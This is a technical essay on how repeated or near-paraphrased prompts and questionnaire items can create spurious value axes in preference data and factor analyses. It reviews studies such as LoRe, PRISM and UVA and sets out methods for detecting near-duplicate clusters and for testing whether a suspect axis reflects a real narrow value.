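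Luo and colleagues give a mathematical argument for treating directions of high variance as preferences. They approximate the usual training objective for a reward model, set its gradient to zero and get the equation for a principal axis, a link they call approximate. They do not say that a constant in the approximation is negative (−1/4). Because it is, the approximate objective for centred data gets worse as the variance along the chosen direction increases. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect the largest axes to be the most important preferences, and support for the method has to come from its results.

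Some of those results are good. On a test of preferences for humour, the best of the first 100 heads from one small model picked the right response 96.4% of the time, against 69.0% for an ordinary reward model. Choosing the best head on the test itself inflates its score. But chance does not explain the result, because the test had more than 80 examples, and the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score only about 64%.

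A set of axes can evidently be useful for prediction without each axis being a value. When Luo and colleagues used five examples of a preference to weight the 100 heads of the same small model, average accuracy on five such preferences was 90.0%, up from 71.4% for the ordinary reward model. With the same procedure, 100 random directions reached 84.8%, about 70% of the gain. Random directions did less well with a larger model, and one version fell below the ordinary reward model. Luo and colleagues did not examine the heads individually, so some may well come from a common template.

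### Repeated terms in the loss

Low-rank reward models look for axes in the differences between people, even when those people saw different prompts. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues replace the long rows of R with a few reward functions, which can score any response to any prompt. If R(x, y) is the list of B scores for response y to prompt x, person i's overall score is the weighted sum wᵢ · R(x, y). The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Training chooses the functions and everyone's weights together to minimise

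Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σ log(1 + e^−wᵢ·(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)))

The inner sum covers person i's nᵢ comparisons, and each term is small if the model strongly favours the response that the person chose.

A repeated prompt adds terms to the inner sum. Dividing by nᵢ gives everyone the same total weight, so repeats gain weight only within one person's share. Someone who puts the strawberry question to 500 pairs of models counts for no more than someone with four comparisons. But if six of a person's ten comparisons come from one template, that template determines 60% of the person's contribution. And if a collector asks everyone to spend a third of their conversations on controversial subjects, as PRISM did, about a third of the whole loss concerns those subjects. Freedman, who builds on LoRe, writes the loss as a plain sum over all comparisons, so a prolific user counts for more than others.

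The analyst sets the number of functions, B, in advance, so a prompt family may displace another function but does not increase the total. Suppose there is room for one more function. One for a prompt family would lower the loss by 0.30 on each of that family's comparisons, while one for a broad value would lower it by 0.05 on 40% of all comparisons. The broad value's function would therefore lower the average loss by 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. The family's function would lower it by 0.015 if the family makes up 5% of the weighted data, and by 0.03 if it makes up 10%. Training would favour the broad value at 5% and the family at 10%, even with no change in anyone's preferences.

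Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM. They learned the functions from 643 people, then fitted only the weights for another 643, using fewer than four comparisons per person on average. LoRe predicted 71.0% of the new people's other choices, compared with 61.0% for a single reward model trained for everyone. This is strong evidence that people differ in ways that a few functions can capture, but weaker evidence that the functions are broad values. The test comparisons came from the same pool of conversations, so a function that applied only to abortion prompts could still have helped predict choices on the abortion prompts in the test.

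A poor set of functions may also stay in use for a long time. To save computation, Freedman proposes learning the functions once and keeping them fixed for years, while new groups of people answer a small selection of the original questions and receive their own weights. But if one of the functions reflects a prompt family in the first dataset, every later group would receive a weight on it, and a value missing at the start would have no function to express it. Freedman's experiments do not test this risk, since they use six hand-specified moral dimensions and simulated people. When the fitted reward models vote on candidate answers, Freedman's preferred voting rule gives the same outcome if someone adds a near-duplicate of a candidate, but this does not protect the functions behind the vote.

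### When a choice of topic looks like a value

People who write their own prompts differ in what they ask as well as in what they prefer. Two PRISM participants might have identical values and both like direct answers, but one asks only about abortion and the other only about immigration. If LoRe has a separate function for directness on each topic, most of the first person's weight goes to the abortion function and most of the second person's to the immigration function. Because each person's weights add up to 1, the two then appear far apart. Their agreement would have been obvious if they had judged the same prompts.

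Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts by topic and found that some topics were more common among people of particular backgrounds, although a varied set of people wrote about every topic. An axis that reflected topics would therefore correlate with background too, and an analyst might mistake the correlation for proof that the axis measures a cultural value.

The same doubt applies to comparisons between groups. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models on topics of their own choosing. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Older and younger people may want different things from a model, but if they also asked about different things, some of the gap could come from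 the models' strengths on those subjects.

Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's removes part of the problem. Two responses to a prompt about abortion are normally both about abortion, so much of the subject cancels. The subject stays in the difference if one response discusses abortion and the other avoids it.

### Subject-specific features in PRISM

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found this in PRISM, in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input by a few active features from a fixed-length list and reconstructs the input from them. Training adjusts the features to make the reconstructions as close to the originals as possible. Here each input was the difference between the embeddings of two responses, and about four of the 32 features were active for each pair.

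Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each of seven preference datasets. For each feature, they gave a language model five response pairs on which the feature was strongly active and asked for a short description. They kept the description if it matched the feature's activity on 300 new pairs better than chance would explain. They then estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed the description check. Only about 5 of 32 principal components did, which suggests that axes like those of a Decomposed Reward Model may be hard to name reliably.

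In PRISM, 23 features passed, and three of them concern a single subject. The table shows these three and a much broader feature.

| Feature of a response | Share of pairs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply | 23% | +44% |
| Substantive information in reply to an abortion prompt | 4% | +11% |
| Neutral, on-topic discussion of religion | 6% | +9% |
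| No substantive information on Israel–Palestine | 2% | −18% |

The pattern resembles the one in the compassion survey, with a broad preference for real answers and narrower versions of it for subjects that came up often. A narrow feature can get onto the list because a feature improves the reconstructions in proportion to how often it is active and how large a difference it accounts for. One that applies to 4% of pairs can therefore be included if the difference is large. The date of collection may matter too. Kirk and colleagues gathered the conversations between 22 November and 22 December 2023, in the early months of the war in Gaza, and conversations from another year might not have produced a feature for Israel–Palestine.

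Movva and colleagues treat the abortion feature as one sign that PRISM's participants wanted models to engage with contentious subjects in a balanced way, and do not call it spurious. They also give a different reason for the kind of features PRISM yields, based on a comparison with Community Alignment, another preference dataset. Both projects gave people the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values, but PRISM's features are largely about tone and whether the model answers at all, while Community Alignment's are about content, such as budget or luxury, tradition, and the environment. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference to how each project sampled responses. PRISM drew them independently from 21 models, some of which declined prompts that others answered, while Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with "diverse values".

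Response sampling is therefore a rival explanation for the abortion feature. If all 21 models had answered every abortion prompt equally fully, no number of such prompts would have produced it. But if hardly anyone had asked about abortion, the same refusals would probably have shown up only in the broad feature. The feature seems to need both a contrast between refusals and fuller answers and enough prompts where that contrast appears, and we cannot tell how much each contributed by comparing the two datasets. The same instruction also did not guarantee the same prompts. Published examples from Community Alignment include requests for formal outfits and for help building a website, which few models would refuse.

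### Repetition in the responses

Responses can also repeat one another. Three of PRISM's 23 described features are about not mentioning that the speaker is an AI. One is for not mentioning it at all, one is for avoiding the words "As an AI", and one is for not calling oneself a conversational assistant. A stock phrase that many models shared therefore produced about as many features as the topics of abortion, religion and Israel–Palestine combined.

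In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability appears in 13% of pairs and lowers a response's win rate by 34%. This may reflect a dislike of off-topic answers rather than a strong anti-environmental value. Most of the annotators (75%) described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues found that the responses often brought up the environment where it was irrelevant. For example, when asked for stylish clothes for a formal event, the model recommended renting or thrift shopping to protect the planet. The request for diverse values had apparently worked like a template, adding much the same environmental message to responses on many subjects.

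Features can also appear without dividing people much. Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment's annotator labels to estimate how much each feature's effect varied from person to person. The most divisive feature was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators. A feature for whether a response discussed food appeared in 7% of pairs but had almost no effect on choices. Its standard deviation was 0.07, among the lowest. Food is common enough in the responses to get a feature, but it is a poor candidate for a value axis.

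The number of features depends partly on the list length the analyst chooses. Lengthening the list from 32 to 128 raises the number of distinct, describable features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72, but does not improve the prediction of choices across the seven datasets. The features are fairly stable, since on another of the datasets Movva and colleagues got similar ones after changing the embedding model or the random starting point. This rules out some accidents of computation but not the effects of repetition in the data, because the runs used the same prompts and responses.

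### When redundancy blurs dimensions

Redundant items do not always add dimensions. In a pilot for HUMAINE, their framework for comparing models, Petrova and colleagues had 514 people complete six everyday tasks, each with a different model, and rate the experience on 30 criteria. The criteria, which included effectiveness, usefulness, accuracy, clarity and flexibility, overlapped heavily, and a person who liked a conversation probably rated it highly on most of them.

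Petrova and colleagues expected five factors, but when they fitted that model, some correlations between factors came out above 1. Task effectiveness and reasoning, for instance, correlated at 1.006. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, and an estimate like this usually means the model has split one factor into two. They settled on four dimensions. The first combines task performance and reasoning. Its eight criteria have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.969, so they correlate at about 0.80 on average.

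The outcome differs from the compassion survey's because the overlap ran across the intended factors rather than within just one. Suppose two groups of eight criteria each have within-group correlations of 0.80. If criteria from different groups correlate at 0.30, the second eigenvalue is 6.6 − 2.4 = 4.2, and the groups are easy to tell apart. If they correlate at 0.70, the second eigenvalue falls to 1.0. At 0.80 it is 0.2, the same as the remaining eigenvalues, so the groups have merged. Repetition creates an extra axis when it makes some items more like each other than like the rest, but when it makes all the items alike, it hides distinctions that people might make if the criteria were clearer.

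### Direct and indirect evidence

None of these studies planted a prompt family of known size in preference data and counted the axes before and after, so the claim that such families produce spurious value axes rests on the arithmetic and on indirect evidence. The closest experiments used personality questionnaires with over-represented facets. In preference data, the closest evidence is the subject-specific features of PRISM, which have at least one other explanation. Movva and colleagues also limited how many examples they took from each Reddit forum so that no forum would dominate the features, but they do not report results without the limit.

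The arithmetic is most reliable for principal components, where a family's effect follows from its share and its variance. However, the example's result depends heavily on the variance of 30, which is invented. At a 5% share, a family with a variance of 3 would give only 1.10, too little to stand out from the noise in the example. Low-rank reward models are harder to predict because training can change the reward functions, and one function may represent both a family and a broader value.

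## Finding near-paraphrase clusters

An analyst has to find the repeated items before judging whether repetition produced an axis. It makes sense to check the records of where the items came from first, then the items' wording, and then people's answers. Checking the records takes almost no effort and can resolve many cases, and wording is available for every item. Statistics on the answers come closest to measuring what distorts a factor analysis, but they work much better when the analyst already suspects particular items.

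### Provenance

A developer who generates prompts from a template or a seed question knows which ones belong together and only has to record the grouping. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether reward models can follow different people's preferences. Each of its 1,097 cases has twelve prompts derived from one seed prompt, consisting of four that ask for different styles of answer and two rewordings of each. A column with the seed's number would therefore sort all 13,164 prompts into groups of twelve. Comparing texts might well miss some of these relations. For example, the prompts derived from a seed about the definition of armed robbery include a request for precise legal wording and a request for help explaining the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop.

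The useful things to record are the template, the seed, the person or model that wrote the prompt, the date, and the dataset it first appeared in. The original dataset matters because collections borrow from one another. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) cites an audit that traced 1.45 million maths training problems to twenty original sources.

Records of where prompts came from can miss some near-paraphrases, though. Many people typed the strawberry question into Arena without using a shared template. A template can also be so general that its prompts have little in common. For example, "Is it ever right to ...?" could be completed with "lie to a friend", "evade tax" or "have an abortion". A shared origin is a good reason to examine prompts together, but the analyst still has to read some of them.

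### Exact matches and shared wording

The simplest text search normalises the prompts, removing differences that shouldn't matter, and then looks for identical ones. Zhou and Li converted every prompt to lower case, deleted everything except letters and digits, and compared the results. This removed 712 of 4,275 prompts. A search by embeddings then removed another 192, so the text search found nearly four fifths of the duplicates removed.

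Normalisation can remove differences that matter. If it strips symbols, "x + 1" and "x − 1" both become "x1", which is a real hazard in a benchmark that includes maths problems. Punctuation seldom matters as much to the meaning of prompts about values.

A looser method measures shared wording. *SkillCenter* (2026), which describes a library of written skills for AI agents, splits each text into overlapping runs of five words and estimates the share of runs that two texts have in common. This finds lightly edited copies of long prompts, but it misses paraphrases and is nearly useless for short questionnaire items. For example, "Hurting animals is wrong" has only four words, so it contains no run of five.

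### Cosine similarity and greedy clustering

Embeddings can find paraphrases that share few words. The usual measure for two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The analyst computes it for every pair of items, or for each item and its nearest neighbours if the dataset is large, and treats pairs above some threshold as near-duplicates.

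Pairs of near-paraphrases still have to be grouped into clusters. Zhou and Li used greedy clustering, which usually takes the prompts one at a time. The first prompt starts a cluster and represents it. Each later prompt joins an existing cluster if it is similar enough to that cluster's representative, and otherwise starts its own.

The greedy method's result can depend on the order in which it processes the prompts. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.75, B and C also 0.75, and A and C only 0.55. If A comes first, B joins it and C ends up alone. If B comes first, all three form one cluster. Linking every pair above the threshold avoids this problem, but a long chain of small changes can then join two unrelated prompts. An analyst can run the greedy method on several random orders and read the prompts that keep changing clusters.

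In preference data, identical prompts can still come with different choices, since the responses may differ. After grouping the prompts into families, the analyst can check whether the difference vectors within each family point the same way.

### Why thresholds do not carry over

Arena counts two prompts as duplicates if their cosine similarity is 0.70 or more, a threshold its staff chose by reading example pairs. Zhou and Li's benchmark also uses 0.70, with a different embedding model, both to discard seed prompts that were too alike and to check that rewordings had kept their meaning. The R package *semanticfa* flags pairs of questionnaire items at 0.85, and *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on breaking text into separate factual claims, uses 0.92.

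| Source | Embedding model | Texts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | text-embedding-3-small | User prompts | 0.70 |
| Zhou and Li | EmbeddingGemma-300M | Benchmark prompts | 0.70 |
| *semanticfa* | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Personality items | 0.85 |
| *CREDENCE* | BGE-large | Factual claims | 0.92 |

Similarity thresholds are not directly comparable across embedding models, so Arena is not necessarily more lenient than *CREDENCE*. Features that most texts share, such as being English sentences, push all the embeddings in broadly the same direction, more so in some models than in others. In *semanticfa*'s worked example, items from entirely different personality domains had an average similarity of 0.57, so a threshold of 0.70 would leave little room above that background. In the BGE-large model, "X said Y" and "According to X, Y" score about 0.93 to 0.95, so a threshold of 0.92 is just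 low enough to catch them.

A cosine threshold chosen for one model or set of texts can fail badly on another. *SkillCenter* applied a threshold of 0.9 to the same texts with seven embedding models, and the share of texts flagged as near-duplicates ranged from 49% to 93%. The high-scoring pairs its researchers read were different skills on related topics, and none were paraphrases. Even under the same model, a set of prompts that all open with "Do you think the government should" will have higher background similarity than a mixed set.

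### Setting a threshold from labelled pairs

A better way to choose a threshold is to label some pairs by hand and see which scores the real duplicates get. Xin did this for maths problems, comparing sixteen training datasets with six benchmarks to learn which rules for removing leaked test questions were reliable.

An automated search produced 21,796 candidate pairs. Xin sampled 594 of them across five bands of similarity, because a random sample might contain very few pairs near the threshold. Two reviewers labelled every sampled pair without seeing its score or each other's answer. Their options included the same problem, the same template with different numbers, a related problem and an unrelated one. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third review settled the rest. Before any labelling, Xin required that at least 90% of flagged pairs be correct. The plan was to choose the threshold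 using 448 of the pairs and test it on the other 146, which came from different collections and benchmark questions.

An analyst who samples pairs by similarity band needs to weight the results by the number of pairs in each band. Suppose 9,000 candidate pairs score between 0.70 and 0.90 and 1,000 score higher, and the analyst labels 100 from each group. If 10 of the lower group and 90 of the higher group are duplicates, half the labelled pairs are duplicates. But these rates imply about 900 duplicates in each full group, so only about 18% of all pairs above a threshold of 0.70 would be duplicates.

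None of Xin's five cosine-similarity thresholds, from 0.80 to 0.98, met the target. On the 448 pairs, only about 22% of the pairs flagged at the best threshold were true matches. Results were better on the other 146, but raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also missed many more true matches. A threshold of 0.80 found 99% of the true matches, but only 16% of the pairs it flagged were correct. At 0.95, those figures were 63% and 82%. Some of the false alarms came from shared wording rather than cosine similarity, because every version of the rule also flagged pairs with enough wording in common. At 0.98, this part of the rule produced all the false alarms among the 448 pairs.

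A rule that used a language model to judge many of the doubtful pairs did much better. On the 146 pairs, it was right 98% of the time and found 98% of the matches among the candidates. For value data, this suggests collecting candidates with a low cosine threshold and then having a person or a language model read them.

The question given to labellers should also fit the purpose of the search. Xin counted two problems with the same template but different numbers as a false match, because training on one does not reveal the answer to the other. Someone looking for prompt families would count the same pair as a correct match. For value data, a suitable question might be "Would almost anyone who takes a side on one of these take the same side on the other?" Labellers can only guess at the answer, so the search must then examine the responses.

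### Residual correlations and Yen's Q3

The crudest check on responses is to flag pairs of items with a high raw correlation. *Development and Validation of a New Measure of Work Annoyance* mentions a cutoff of 0.71, at which two items share half their variance. In the twenty-item compassion survey, the animal items correlate at 0.70, so this rule would narrowly miss all fifteen pairs. The rule can also flag two items on different subjects only because both measure the broad trait very well.

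Residual correlations deal with the second problem by removing the trait first. The best-known version is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. The analyst fits a model with the intended dimensions, estimates each person's position ĝ, and subtracts the answer the model predicts from the answer the person gave:

dᵢ = xᵢ − E(xᵢ | ĝ)

Q3 for items i and j is the correlation between dᵢ and dⱼ across people. If the items are locally independent, Q3 tends to be slightly negative, around −1/(p − 1) for p items, because the estimate of g already uses the same answers. With twenty items that is about −0.05. Analysts often compare each pair's Q3 with the average for the whole table and look closely at pairs that exceed it by 0.2 or more.

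Residual correlations can understate how much near-paraphrases overlap, because they depend on the fitted model. If we knew each person's true level of compassion, the residuals of two animal items would correlate at 0.57. But the analyst has to estimate compassion from the survey itself, and the fitted factor shifts towards the six animal items and absorbs some of what they share. Fitting one factor to the correlations by least squares leaves a residual correlation of only 0.31. With ten animal items it would be 0.17, low enough to escape notice, even though the larger cluster makes the problem worse.

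Edwards, Houts and Cai, whose work CRESST (2017) summarises, propose another check that drops one item at a time and examines how stable the model's other estimates are. The kind of change to look for occurred in the Edinburgh Depression Scale, where one item's loading fell when researchers dropped its close neighbour.

### Unique Variable Analysis

The psychometricians Alexander Christensen, Luis Eduardo Garrido and Hudson Golino developed Unique Variable Analysis (UVA), which looks for redundant items without fitting a factor model. *Measuring the influence of beliefs in belief networks* (2021) applies UVA to survey questions about politics and notes this advantage.

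UVA starts by turning the items into a network. The weight w of the link between two items is their partial correlation, meaning the correlation that remains after controlling for all the other items. The estimation method shrinks weak links, many of them to exactly zero. UVA then calculates the weighted topological overlap of each pair, which is high when two items have a strong link to each other and similar links to everything else. Merritt and Christensen (2022), in *An Experimental Study of Dimension Reduction Methods on Machine Learning Algorithms*, give the formula as

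ωᵢⱼ = (Σᵤ wᵢᵤwᵤⱼ + wᵢⱼ) / (min(dᵢ, dⱼ) + 1 − wᵢⱼ)

where u runs over the other items and dᵢ is the sum of item i's links.

An example network has four items: two paraphrases about animals (A and B), one item about prisoners (C) and one about refugees (D). The links are as follows.

| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| A–B | 0.50 |
| A–C and B–C | 0.20 |
| A–D and B–D | 0.10 |
| C–D | 0.20 |

The links of A add up to 0.80, as do those of B. Through C and D, the two paraphrases share 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.05. Their overlap is therefore

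(0.05 + 0.50) / (0.80 + 1 − 0.50) = 0.55 / 1.30 = 0.42

For A and C, the shared part is 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.12, and the smaller sum of links is C's 0.60. The overlap is (0.12 + 0.20) / (0.60 + 1 − 0.20) = 0.23.

The recommended cutoff is 0.25, so UVA would flag the two paraphrases but not the item about prisoners. EGAnet is the standard software, and its documentation, *Unique Variable Analysis*, advises against changing the cutoff. The software lists pairs above 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 so that users can see which ones fall just below the cutoff.

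The cutoff comes from simulations in which the developers knew which items were locally dependent. They generated continuous, five-point and yes-or-no answers with varying amounts of skew, and compared UVA with two other methods. One looked for pairs of items whose errors a flexible factor model would need to treat as correlated, and the other used partial correlations with resampling. UVA performed best overall, and fixed cutoffs worked better than tests of statistical significance. According to Merritt and Christensen, a cutoff of 0.25 gave the best balance between false positives and overall accuracy. For yes-or-no answers, the networks worked best with tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly two attitudes correlate when each answer shows only which side of a threshold a person is on. This is relevant to preference data because most records are a choice between two responses.

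*Exploratory Graph Analysis*, an online tutorial, runs UVA on 25 personality items answered by 2,800 people. Only one pair, "Get angry easily" and "Get irritated easily", passes the cutoff, with an overlap of 0.43. The next highest overlap is 0.23, between not talking a lot and finding it difficult to approach others, which are related but not the same. The tutorial warns against letting the software delete items without anyone reading them.

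### Large clusters can escape

UVA can miss clusters of several near-paraphrases because it relies on partial correlations, which control for all the other items. If a survey has six versions of one question, controlling for four of them leaves little correlation between the other two.

The algebra is short. Suppose m interchangeable items have links of weight p to one another and to nothing else. Then

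ω = ((m − 2)p² + p) / ((m − 2)p + 1) = p

so the overlap is just the partial correlation, which for interchangeable items cannot exceed 1/(m − 1). For six items the ceiling is 0.20. A uniform cluster of six or more can never reach the cutoff, however alike its items are.

The table below shows the results of applying both response methods to the compassion survey, with fourteen distinct items and a growing number of paraphrases. It uses exact correlations with no sampling error or shrinkage.

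| Paraphrases | Residual correlation after fitting one factor | Weighted topological overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Real items are less uniform, so some pairs in a large cluster may still pass. The software also repeats the analysis after merging or removing what it finds, but repeating it doesn't help if the first run finds nothing.

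The remedy is to test suspected paraphrases two at a time. If the analyst keeps two of the six animal items, sets the other four aside and runs UVA on the remaining sixteen items, the pair has an overlap of 0.43 and is easy to detect. This only works if the analyst has already identified the six from evidence other than the responses, which is the main reason to begin with the items' provenance and text.

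### When text and responses disagree

Similar wording is a fairly weak guide to similar answers. In *semanticfa*'s comparison with answers from 874,434 respondents, the similarity of two items' embeddings correlated at 0.46 with the correlation between people's answers to them, which leaves nearly four fifths of the variation unexplained.

Embeddings are especially poor at telling a statement from its opposite. One widely used model gave "I am the life of the party" a similarity of 0.35 to "I keep in the background" and 0.32 to "I make friends easily". Straightforward negations cause little trouble in the search, because people who agree with one version will mostly disagree with the other, and the strong negative correlation shows that the items repeat each other. EGAnet ignores the sign of the overlap for this reason. *semanticfa* also offers a model that processes both sentences together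 and estimates whether one implies or contradicts the other.

Items that differ by only one word can draw different judgments. Many people who accept "Doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die" would reject "Doctors should be allowed to help mentally ill patients die." Merging the two would erase a disagreement that a study of values ought to find. Even true paraphrases may draw different judgments, at least from machines. Zhou and Li gave 24 reward models three wordings of the same request, and the most consistent model ranked four responses in the same order for all three wordings only about 60% of the time.

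Items can also draw similar answers without being worded alike. In a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms that *semanticfa* describes, insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the items' wording, probably because the two tend to occur together. In preference data, a prompt about abortion and a prompt about vaccines might draw identical choices because one response answers and the other declines. Searching the prompts would not connect them, and calling them paraphrases would be a mistake because a general dislike of refusals could be a broad value.

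UVA can also run on embeddings instead of answers. *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE* does this to remove repetitive machine-written items before anyone has answered them. In *semanticfa*'s example, UVA on the embeddings flagged eleven pairs and the plain 0.85 threshold flagged seven, with five pairs in common. Both results are evidence about wording, so agreement between them adds no evidence about how people respond.

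The table sets out what to do for each combination. "Dependent" means locally dependent, whether the remaining correlation is positive or negative.

| Text | Responses | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Dependent | A near-paraphrase cluster | Treat the items as one family and apply a remedy |
| Similar | Not dependent | A small change in wording matters to people | Keep both, after checking that enough people answered both |
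| Different | Dependent | A shared contrast in the responses, or a value missing from the model | Keep both, look for the cause, and test any axis they produce |
| Different | Not dependent | Separate items | Keep both |

Some researchers already require both kinds of evidence. *The Longitudinal Interplay Between Loneliness and Depressive Symptoms During Late Childhood* treated two items as redundant only if their overlap exceeded 0.25 both times the children answered and the items had nearly the same meaning. When the answers overlap but theory separates the items, an analyst can run the analysis once with the items separate and once with them combined. *A Network Analysis of Childhood Psychological Abuse and Overgeneralized Autobiographical Memory* did this after a statistical check flagged brooding and reflective pondering, among other pairs. Its main network kept all twenty variables,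 and a second network combined the overlapping ones.

### Sparse preference data

All the response methods assume that many people answered both items in a pair, but in preference data that is often false. If 1,500 people each judge ten prompts drawn at random from 1,000, an average of 0.14 people judge both prompts in a given pair, and only about one pair in eight has at least one person who judged both.

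If any people answered both prompts, their number should appear beside the residual correlation. With 20 such people, chance alone will often produce values as large as 0.4 in either direction. With 100, the range is about ±0.2, which matches the usual warning level for Q3, and with 400 it is about ±0.1. Software that fills in missing correlations or skips empty cells without warning can hide how little evidence there is. A pair with similar text and only eight shared respondents shouldn't go in the "not dependent" row of the table, because eight people are too few to show whether the responses are dependent.

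Pooling pairs by family provides more data. A family of 40 prompts contains 780 pairs, so the same dataset would have about 105 cases of one person judging two of its members. For each judgment, the analyst subtracts the model's predicted probability from the actual choice, coded 1 or 0, and standardises the result. The average product of these residuals over the 105 cases estimates how strongly the family's members depend on one another. The same average for pairs from different families provides a baseline, since some people's choices may be more predictable than others' on every subject. To calculate a margin of error, the analyst should resample people rather than pairs, because a person who judged five prompts from the family contributes ten of the cases.

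Pooling only works if choices are coded consistently. In a questionnaire, "agree" means the same thing for every version of a statement. In preference data, the order of the two responses is usually arbitrary, so an analyst who codes choices by position might code the response that favours autonomy as 1 for one prompt and 0 for the next. Positive and negative products would then cancel, and a tight family would appear to have no dependence. The analyst has to code choices by the content of the responses, such as autonomy against protection of life. If the responses in a family show no common contrast, it may not be a family in the sense that matters for value axes.

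If each prompt went to a single person who never saw another member of its family, the analyst cannot measure dependence between items from the responses. The analyst must then identify families from provenance and text alone, and should treat them as provisional. Having a few hundred people each answer two prompts from every large suspected family would supply most of the missing evidence, at a small fraction of the cost of collecting the original data.

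## Testing whether an axis is an artefact or a narrow real value

Once an analyst has found the items that repeat one another, the most direct test of a suspect axis is to rerun the analysis with more or fewer of them. Two studies of personality questionnaires did this with real answers.

### Changing the mix of items

*Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* reports three studies with a total of 1,553 participants. Earlier factor analyses had suggested that problems with the sense of self fall outside the five-factor model, which describes personality by five broad traits, including neuroticism. The researchers analysed a 15-scale measure of self-pathology together with a five-factor questionnaire. Self-pathology formed a factor separate from neuroticism when they entered all 15 scales, but loaded with neuroticism when they entered only some of them. They found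 this in two independent samples with two different five-factor questionnaires.

They then got the same result with 12 measures of social withdrawal and sociability, but only partly replicated it with 17 measures of anxiousness. Anxiousness may be too close to the core of neuroticism. If the scales share little variance beyond the broad trait, adding more of them does little to produce a new factor.

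*Maladaptive Variants of Adaptive Traits and Bloated Specific Factors* took the opposite approach. In 23 of its 25 sets of analyses, the over-represented items separated from their original broad trait. Together, the two papers show that a researcher can make a factor appear or disappear by choosing which scales to include.

But they don't show that self-pathology is just neuroticism. The animal axis in the compassion survey also vanishes when only one animal item remains, even though people in that example have a real attitude to animals. It would vanish too if the items shared only a reaction to the word "pain". Refitting with fewer items shows that the axis is prominent because of the number of items, but not what those items have in common.

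Calling a subject "over-represented" assumes an agreed list of subjects, as does the word "evenly" in the definition of a spurious axis. A psychiatrist who treats personality disorders could reply that ordinary five-factor questionnaires ask too little about the self, and that fifteen scales correct the shortage. The proportions therefore need a justification from outside the factor analysis. A language model developer might match the share of each subject in users' real requests, which would probably mean very few prompts about abortion and many about rewriting emails. A developer who wanted to know where users' morals differ would choose another mix, and could get different axes from the same people.

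### The case for narrow traits

Some psychologists think that reducing questionnaires to a few broad traits discards much of the information in them. Narrow traits within a broad one may relate to an outcome in opposite directions and cancel out. Within extraversion, for instance, cheerful people tend to have a slightly higher body mass index (BMI) and active people a lower one, so the overall extraversion score is a poor predictor of BMI.

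In *A bottom-up approach dramatically increases the predictability of body mass*, Arumäe, Vainik and Mõttus (2024) tested how much prediction improves if the analyst starts from single items. They used three datasets with a total of about 100,000 people and 694 personality items, after removing two items about eating. Each person had answered only a random subset of about an eighth of the items. They used a form of regression that limits overfitting, training their models on two datasets and testing them on the third.

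The most telling comparison uses one questionnaire of about 300 items, scored in three ways.

| Predictors | Correlation between predicted and actual BMI |
|---|---|
| Five broad traits | 0.04 |
| Thirty facets | 0.07 |
| The items themselves | 0.25 |

The full set of 694 items reached 0.28. The paper's discussion gives different figures, including 0.05 for both traits and facets and 0.24 for the full set, but the items score much higher in both versions. A correlation of 0.25 is still modest and explains about 6% of the variance. It would probably be higher with complete answers.

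Arumäe and colleagues also looked for narrow factors. They selected 242 items that correlated with BMI in the same direction in two datasets, factor-analysed each dataset separately, and kept 14 factors that appeared in both, such as anger, disorganization and obedience. Many items in the pool overlapped and some were nearly identical, which they considered an advantage because it let factors form around shared content. Some of the 14 may therefore be bloated specific factors. Even so, several predicted BMI better than any broad trait. Immoderation correlated with BMI at 0.18 in absolute value, while no broad trait exceeded 0.04.

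This is a serious objection to discarding every narrow axis. An analyst who had kept only the five broad traits would have concluded that personality is almost unrelated to body weight. If attitudes to animals predict what people eat, or attitudes to abortion predict which answers they will accept from a language model, the analyst loses predictive information by folding them into general compassion or respect for autonomy.

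The study gives less support to the factors themselves. The narrow factors together predicted BMI at 0.12, and so did a set containing only the best item from each. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the test dataset was also used in selecting the items. The 161 selected items that belonged to none of the factors reached 0.26. So the useful information was in the narrow content and did not depend on having five or eight versions of a question. An analyst can keep a subject in the data without treating it as a separate axis.

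### What each explanation predicts

A suspect axis may reflect a shared reaction to some wording, a real but narrow value, or a broad value that the cluster happens to measure well. No single test separates all three, but they lead to different patterns of results.

| Test | Only the wording | A narrow value | A broad value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one item per cluster | Axis disappears | Axis usually disappears | Axis remains |
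| Write new items on the same subject | New items do not join it | New items join it | New items join it |
| Hold out the whole family | Axis disappears and predicts nothing outside the family | Axis disappears, but may predict closely related subjects | Axis reappears from other items |
| Predict an outside criterion | Adds nothing | Adds something for related behaviour | Adds something for many kinds of behaviour |
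| Repeat in another population | Returns with the old items only | Returns with new items where people disagree on the subject | Returns with new items on many subjects |

The tests run roughly from least to most effort. The first and third need only the existing data, but it makes sense to write new items before running the third so that it can include them. The analyst should decide in advance what will count as a pass, because five tests with flexible standards will usually yield at least one encouraging result.

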